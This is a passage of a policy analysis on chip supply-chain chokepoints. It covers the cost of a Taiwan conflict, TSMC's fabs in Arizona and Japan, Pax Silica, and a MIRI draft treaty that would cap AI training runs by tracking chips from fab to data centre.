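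Most of the result depends on the assumption that factories cut output in proportion to the chips they lose. This is reasonable for a single year, because carmakers needed 6 to 18 months to approve replacements for Nexperia's simple chips, though stockpiles would reduce the loss. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15 per cent of world output. Bloomberg Economics leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and warns that a crash in AI shares could add to the American loss.

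Its estimate for a blockade is about $5.9 trillion. AllMind AI's *Taiwan conflict ‘catastrophic’ for China* cites a much lower estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group of $2 trillion to $3 trillion, which apparently leaves out sanctions and other knock-on effects. A smaller crisis might barely interrupt chip exports. In one scenario in the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, China tries to quarantine the main ports for several weeks, and American warships escort merchant ships through without incident.

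### Whose dependence deters whom

Taiwan's leaders sometimes call the world's need for their chips a "silicon shield". Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) describes and disputes the argument that this dependence deters China from invading and gives the United States a reason to help Taiwan. The paper adds that belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending.

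China depends on Taiwan more for some products than for others. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to hurt Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, whose phones use processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek, but expects Huawei's domestic supply chain to partly protect it. China has much less left to lose in AI chips. Huawei has been cut off from TSMC since 2020, Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China, and the November rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Export controls have removed much of the AI industry's ability to deter China, by Clayton and colleagues' measure of a supplier's power.

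China might even gain relative to the United States, because SMIC could keep making chips for Huawei while Nvidia lost its foundry. In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that taking Taiwan could end America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. The United States would not lose its lead immediately, because installed chips keep working for years and Huawei adds comparatively little compute each year.

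American dependence also gives Taiwan only uncertain protection. A paper published by Brookings (2026) argues that Taiwan is not vital to American physical or economic security, and that defending it risks a devastating and possibly nuclear war. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that cooperation on AI chips could strengthen this protection by deepening American interest in Taiwan's security.

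Dependence on Taiwan's chips does not necessarily give a country a reason to fight for them. Bloomberg Economics expects China to overwhelm Taiwan quickly if the United States stays out, and a longer and wider war if it intervenes. A government that cared only about the fabs might therefore press Taiwan to make concessions to China. South Korea and Japan would lose a larger share of their output than China in a war, so they have an especially strong interest in preventing one, but they could try to do so by deterring Beijing or by restraining Taipei.

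### "The Chain of Peace"

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, that the whole supply chain, rather than TSMC, deters an invasion of Taiwan. They reason that conquest can be worthwhile when the prize is oil or farmland, as Japan's leaders calculated when they seized Indonesia's oilfields in the Second World War. TSMC's fabs would be a similar prize if they needed only Taiwanese inputs, but they depend on Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, so an invader could not run them.

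Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that how much a country trades matters less for peace than whether it depends on goods it cannot replace. Russia, for example, redirected its energy exports after 2022 and absorbed the disruption.

Pham and Scholten argue that American policy weakens deterrence in two ways. Export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, so it would lose less in a war, and moving production to the United States gives Americans less reason to defend Taiwan. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They accept that someone who thinks war is likely soon might prefer to preserve the technological lead, because their case assumes that the danger is spread over many years.

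Their argument explains why seizing TSMC would be unprofitable, but profit is probably not Beijing's main motive. Xi Jinping treats unification as central to the Communist Party's legitimacy, and a leader who wanted Taiwan for that reason might accept ruined fabs. The supplier states also already withhold EUV machines from China, so threatening to stop selling them would add no pressure. These states could still threaten to withhold immersion machines, servicing and chips for phones, but the MATCH Act would cut off some of these in peacetime, leaving less to threaten China with.

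### Plans to disable the machines

Denying China EUV machines also gives it more reason to capture TSMC's fabs. Even ten working machines from TSMC would give China more EUV capacity than its own programme is likely to have for years.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion of Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate.

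A remote command to disable ASML's machines needs a working connection, and Bloomberg Economics thinks China might cut Taiwan's undersea cables at the start of a war. ASML would have to act before the cables were cut, or the machines would need to lock themselves after losing contact. Nobody has said publicly whether the machines can do this, or who would give the order to disable them. An order given during a false alarm would cause the shortage that the supplier states fear.

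The need for spare parts is a more dependable safeguard because nobody has to give an order for it to work. The Bangkok Post reported that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's parts, but gave no timeframe. TSMC's engineers do some routine maintenance, but they cannot make replacements for Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's laser.

Disabled machines would still help China's engineers. The optics are the main weakness of the Shenzhen prototype, and each machine contains a full set of Zeiss mirrors that a shut-off command would leave undamaged. Dismantling the machines could supply parts for a few others and many mirrors to study, though it would not teach China to polish new ones. To prevent that, someone would have to destroy the optics on site.

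### Fabs abroad

TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Arizona in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment there to $265 billion. It now plans ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. President Trump put the investment at $365 billion at the groundbreaking for a fifth fab on 4 December 2026, but the company corrected him, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

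| Site | Products | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre chips | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Installing tools, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre and A16 chips | Production due by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fifth fab | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December |
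| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Older chips, including image sensors | Adding capacity |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Production due in 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Chips for cars and industry | Under construction |

The dates for Kumamoto's second fab come from TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). The German fab will not make AI chips, so it does not protect their supply.

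TSMC expects about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below to be in Arizona once the site is complete, according to UDN's *台積美國亞利桑那州擴廠 AI產業納美國國安戰略*. It has given no completion date and says the pace will depend on demand. The company is still expanding faster in Taiwan. On its October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

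Buying even 30 per cent of wafers outside Taiwan would help a great deal. Under Clayton and colleagues' cost formula, with σ = 2, losing Taiwan's supply would raise costs twentyfold for a customer that bought 95 per cent of its wafers there, but 3.3-fold for one that bought 70 per cent. The shortage would be worse than under either estimate in the first months, because the remaining fabs would already be full. Arizona would also need enough packaging capacity to finish the chips it made.

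Building fabs outside Taiwan is expensive, but TSMC can afford it. Building and equipping one 2-nanometre fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). TSMC's planned investment in Arizona equals more than four years of its total capital spending at the 2026 rate. The company expects its overseas expansion to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. At its third-quarter revenue, a 4-point drop would cost nearly $1.9 billion a quarter, compared with an operating profit of about $27 billion.

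Running a fab far from Taiwan has brought its own problems. MForum.ru reports that a power failure at a gas supplier stopped production in Arizona for several hours in the third quarter of 2025. TSMC scrapped thousands of wafers, and the site's quarterly profit fell by 99 per cent. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first fab was contributing to profits again by July 2026.

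### Subsidies, tariffs and Taiwan's limits

The American share of world chipmaking fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. Congress responded in 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for the industry. TSMC's share was up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The grants equal 2.5 per cent of TSMC's $265 billion Arizona plan, so they cannot explain most of the plan's growth.

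Trump has relied more on tariffs. In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan announced an agreement that paired lower tariffs with $250 billion of Taiwanese investment and $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to *Trump’s Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026). TSMC attributes the expansion to demand from its American customers. Both reasons are probably real, since a customer that fears tariffs or war will ask for chips made in the United States.

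Taiwanese companies need government approval for large investments abroad, and the government wants to keep the newest technology at home. In late 2025 officials described their policy as "N-2", meaning that a foreign fab should be at least two generations behind the best process in Taiwan. What counts as a generation is debatable. TSMC's A16 process, for example, is a refinement of its 2-nanometre process. If A16 counts as a separate generation, the 3-nanometre process is two generations behind it; otherwise it is only one behind.

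The limit may have little effect on Arizona in the near term, because TSMC would start new processes close to its Taiwanese research staff anyway. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14, the successor to the 2-nanometre process, in 2028, and has set no date for A14 in Arizona. If Taiwan were lost, the American fabs could continue with the processes they already had but would struggle to develop the next one without the engineers in Hsinchu.

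### Who would control dispersed production

Moving fabs to Arizona or Kumamoto keeps them within the group of supplier states, which could still agree to refuse a buyer, but it changes the balance among those states. The US government has direct authority over a fab in Phoenix and can stop its exports without the foreign direct product rule. In a shortage, it could press TSMC to serve American customers first. Taiwan would lose some of its influence over both decisions, while Japan, which now supplies mainly materials and tools, would gain a fab able to make AI chips.

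Pham and Scholten support this kind of dispersal. A fab in Arizona gives the United States some protection but still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. They oppose reproducing the entire chain inside the United States, because Washington would then need its allies less and have less reason to defend Taiwan.

Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, began in Washington on 12 December 2025 and extends well beyond the supplier states. Its declaration's first signatories alongside the United States were Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined in February 2026 and the European Union in June, when membership reached 24. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 members, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United Arab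 Emirates, Qatar and Kazakhstan, but not Taiwan, which attended the launch as a guest.

Pax Silica's members have made broad commitments to joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology, according to Particle News' *US and partners sign Pax Silica to build trusted AI supply chains*. The US government has since announced a group of investors and "Pax Pass", a plan to speed up customs processing for AI goods shipped through Panama. None of these measures requires members to deny anyone chips or chipmaking machines.

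Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators in India saw Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints. The US State Department has presented it as an initiative more about AI than about semiconductors. A separate declaration, which 35 countries signed in June, favours policies for growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica could help its members find new suppliers and investors, but it is not yet an agreement to control AI hardware.

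If advanced fabs were built in India or the Gulf, a war in East Asia would threaten less of the world's supply, but the supplier states would need the consent of more governments to block a sale. They would still have some control over the new fabs. An EUV machine in India would need parts from ASML, as one in Taiwan does, so the Dutch government could eventually shut it down by refusing export licences for those parts. This control would last only as long as ASML had no competitor.

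## A proposed international limit on AI training, enforced through chip production

Export controls use the concentrated supply chain against one country, but the same few suppliers could also help enforce a rule that binds every country, including their own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks such a system would probably lead to human extinction if companies built it with present methods.

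One of them, Barnett, has since asked in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. The question also matters to people who doubt that forecast.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft measures a training run by the total number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
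| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban on training would start well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running their existing models.

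Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not practically break the ban. Members would have 120 days to declare and consolidate their larger clusters, although Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest ones to take two years.

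The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and track every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. A fab that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a surplus and then leave the agreement.

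Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. ASML would therefore need Chinese approval to send an EUV machine to TSMC's fabs in Arizona, and US approval to send one to SMIC.

### Counting chips from the fab to the data centre

The draft leaves inspection methods to an annex that nobody has written, but it names the steps to monitor: making the processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, with EUV machines as a key input. Inspectors could compare the counts at these steps, much as an auditor compares a company's purchases with its sales.

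Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers in a month for a processor like the H200's. Suppose also that each wafer has 14 EUV layers and yields 30 good dies, as in the earlier estimate of an EUV machine's output, and that 95 per cent of the packaged chips work.

| What inspectors count | Expected number | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV exposures | 140,000 | 14 per wafer |
| Whole dies | 650,000 | 65 per wafer |
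| Good dies | 300,000 | 30 per wafer |
| HBM stacks | 1.8 million | 6 per processor |
| Working packaged chips | 285,000 | 95% of 300,000 |
| Servers | about 35,600 | 8 chips each |

Inspectors would first list the EUV machines. Only about 300 are in use, and ASML knows who bought them. Inspectors would then check the machines' logs to see whether a fab had printed more wafers than it declared. An extra 1,000 wafers would add 14,000 exposures to the logs. The same machines print phone chips, so inspectors would also need each fab's whole production plan.

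Testing is a weaker point. If someone stole 10,000 good dies and reported them as faulty, the apparent yield would fall only from 46.2 to 44.6 per cent, which could pass for an ordinary bad month. Inspectors would have to keep the rejected dies until they could watch them being destroyed. The draft already has a similar rule for broken AI chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

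Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks would help catch someone stealing AI processors. Ten thousand hidden processors would need 60,000 stacks, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron keep their own delivery records. The thief would need an accomplice at a second company, probably in another country, or would have to pass off working packages as failures, so inspectors would also need to see the packaging plant's rejects.

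After packaging, each chip could carry a serial number that inspectors check at the server factory and again at the data centre. The draft would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved an AI chip.

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weigh the vehicles that left and X-ray some of them. Chips are harder to monitor this way because hundreds of dies fit in a briefcase and a die's exterior does not show what it can do. Inspectors would have to go inside chip factories, where they might learn the kind of process details that Taiwan imprisoned Chen Li-ming for obtaining. TSMC would be especially reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

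Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants support the family of processes used to make most AI chips, but they give no total for the whole supply chain. As a rough estimate, 300 EUV machines, at ten per fab, would fill 30 fabs, including those of the memory makers. China's advanced fabs and memory plants might add ten more. The first US list of approved packaging companies included 24 companies, some with several plants. Excluding server assembly, the total is probably below 100 sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so the number of sites should not be the main obstacle to monitoring.

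The cross-checks would work less well for Chinese chips. SMIC makes its advanced chips without EUV machines, and half of the AI processors Huawei was expected to make in 2026 probably use no HBM. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on wafer counts at SMIC and on the packaging plants.

### Why chips already sold are harder to track

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than old ones, because they come from a few factories that depend on a few suppliers. Chips already sold are spread among many owners. Smuggled chips may have left no sales or bank records, and some chips are probably in military data centres that no government wants foreigners to enter. Governments that expect an agreement might also hide a stockpile before it takes effect.

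Scher and colleagues argue that finding older chips would still be necessary even though new production would soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, however small their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days.

Intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but finding fewer than about 100 chips is difficult. Tracking production would keep the number of hidden chips from growing, and breakdowns would slowly reduce it, but members would still need inspections and informants to find the chips already hidden. Barnett therefore wants governments to start now, before any agreement exists, by tracking chips and steering small buyers towards renting them in large data centres.

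### When the same result needs fewer chips

Better algorithms are a more serious technical problem than theft. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If r is that factor, a task that needs 100,000 chips today will after t years need

100,000 ÷ rᵗ

chips of the same kind, for a training run of the same length. The table also includes the fivefold rate implied by Ball's figure of 400 per cent a year.

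| Yearly improvement | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 8 years |
| 5 times | 20,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 5.4 years |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | less than 1 | 2.1 years |

At the slowest rate, the task would still need a sizeable data centre after three years, but to keep blocking the same capability, the council would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, close to where monitoring now starts. After eight years, the task would fit on a cluster that is unmonitored under the draft.

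At the fastest rate, the limit would have to fall to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP within three years. A single H100 could do that much computation in under an hour and a half, so no government could enforce the limit without monitoring ordinary computers. Three years at that rate would mean a 216,000-fold improvement in training efficiency, which seems unlikely, and a ban on large training runs might itself slow progress by making new methods harder to test. Even so, a single new method could suddenly defeat a regime designed for the slowest rate. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

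For this reason the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods, ways to spread training over many small clusters, and better AI chips and how to make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

Restrictions on AI research would be much harder to verify than chip production, because a few people with ordinary computers could make progress in secret. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Control of the supply chain can therefore enforce a limit on chips but not on research, and without a limit on research, the chip limit would be useful for only a few years.

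The agreement would also have to start before anyone trained a dangerous model. A model may take 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models fit in about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Governments also need ways to tell what a monitored chip is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. They include meters built into the chip to count its operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. According to estimates Ansari cites, the meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in 2027, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2035. By then China may be mass-producing its own EUV machines. In the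 meantime, the draft would rely on resident inspectors and require chips to be switched off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

### China's consent

A pause by the United States alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even an agreement between the United States and China would eventually fail if other countries stayed out, though Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to persuade or pressure nearly all of them to join.

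The draft agreement offers much that China would want. Chinese companies could buy AI chips from other members, and these purchases would normally be approved. The limit on training would apply equally to American companies, which have far more chips, and China could veto new chipmaking capacity in the United States. The United States might refuse the agreement for the same reasons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign it.

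Export controls affect China's decision in two ways. Barnett recommends controls on chipmaking equipment because they limit the number of chip factories. At a minimum, he would keep the equipment out of countries that seem unlikely to accept inspections. But the same controls give China a reason to build its own equipment and memory chips, and he does not weigh this against the benefit.

A separate Chinese supply chain would add sites to inspect and make China's chip production harder to verify. If Huawei bought its memory from SK Hynix, South Korean records would show roughly how many processors it could make. If the machines, memory and packaging were all Chinese, every record would come from companies under one government, and inspectors could no longer check one country's figures against another's. Selling China more equipment would preserve those outside records but also give it more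 capacity to break the agreement.

One argument for the controls is that they give Washington something to trade. Chinese developers are short of chips, and the harder chips are to get, the more China gains from an agreement that supplies them. The 2025 truce is some evidence for this, since Washington suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals. But Washington can trade away only the controls it is free to lift. If Congress passed the Senate's version of the MATCH Act, which has no expiry date and tells officials to refuse licences, the president could not promise Beijing lithography machines without Congress's approval.

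The opposing argument is that the controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. China's government has watched the restrictions grow for years, and it could reasonably see an inspection scheme as another way to hold back its industry. It has already summoned Nvidia over American proposals to track chips. Location checks would be useful for an agreement, but China would find them harder to accept if they were first used against Chinese buyers.

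Barnett accepts that distrust could lead major powers to refuse inspections, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other. This precedent suggests that the two sides need to trust the inspections more than each other. It has limits, because the two countries had nuclear arsenals of similar size, whereas Huawei is expected to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China might fear that inspections would confirm a permanent disadvantage. US export controls are therefore more likely to help if Washington says early what China could do to have them lifted. So far, Washington has tightened and relaxed them for reasons that had little to do with any limit on AI.

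### Who would hold the power

The draft would give two governments an unusual amount of power. The council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. A country that left would have to give up its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would mean giving up much of its largest export industry.

Countries that never joined would also face consequences. Members would need authorisation to sell them any chip made at 28 nanometres or below, which includes many chips for cars and phones. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre that they believed was being used to develop superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

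Some companies would gain power too. Developers that had already trained models above the limit could keep selling access to them, while newcomers could not legally train a rival. The restrictions on chip research would protect Nvidia and TSMC from competitors with better designs or processes. Barnett's advice to steer small buyers towards rented chips would bring more business to the largest cloud companies.

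Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because, if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They think narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency could limit abuse of the agreement.

This reply depends on the forecast that superintelligence is coming. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept a powerful council to prevent it, but anyone who doubts the forecast would be giving up a great deal for little. Two of the same authors, Barnett and Scher, were also less favourable in an earlier assessment. They rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or similar harm as "Mid" under an international halt, the same as under light regulation, and "High" only under a race by the US government to dominate AI. They preferred the halt mainly because they thought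 it less likely to end in war, misuse or loss of control.

The draft provides for a review conference of all members every three years, but the conference could not overrule the council. A more legitimate version might give other members a vote on amendments and make the harshest powers expire unless those members renewed them. That version would also respond more slowly to a new training method, which is why the draft keeps the council small.

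### Whether the smaller supplier states could press Washington

Tracking chip production would require cooperation from the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, because inspectors would need the records of ASML, SK Hynix and the Japanese suppliers of photoresist and mask blanks. Under the draft, states with specific leverage over AI development might join the council. Whether these three countries could demand a seat, or push a reluctant United States into an agreement, depends on how much leverage their position in the supply chain gives them in a dispute with an ally.

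In November 2022 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said of the talks on immersion machines that "the Americans need us too". Dylan found little support for that claim in interviews with former officials from both governments. None of the former American officials named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. They had delayed it mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances.

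The Dutch seem to have won some concessions. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, called the American restrictions of October 2022 a "down payment" to show the allies that American companies would bear costs too. Dylan gives this limited weight, because Washington would not have adopted the restrictions unless it had expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking. The Dutch government also let ASML keep shipping controlled machines to China in late 2023, but revoked some of those licences in January 2024 after American complaints.

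South Korea may have a stronger position in one respect, because SK Hynix and Samsung make more than four-fifths of the world's HBM and Nvidia could not replace them quickly. Japan could act faster than the Netherlands, since fabs use up photoresist every day, while a fab that misses a delivery from ASML can keep running the machines it has. But SK Hynix would lose its best customers, Japanese chemical companies would lose TSMC, and both countries rely on the United States for their defence. Dylan's test requires a country to withstand American escalation in other fields, which neither could easily do.

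Acting together, the three could stop most production of advanced AI chips, and the United States would have no substitute for several years. But each would be tempted to stay out and keep its sales. Even a united group would probably fail if it asked the United States to end large training runs, because few other demands would require it to give up as much.

The three governments would have a better chance with a smaller request, such as a seat on the council or a requirement that American companies report where their largest clusters are. They could also begin part of the tracking themselves by requiring their companies to report every EUV machine and HBM stack they deliver, and publishing the totals. ASML and SK Hynix would want to keep individual customers' orders secret, but totals alone would let other governments estimate how many of the most advanced AI chips the world could make.
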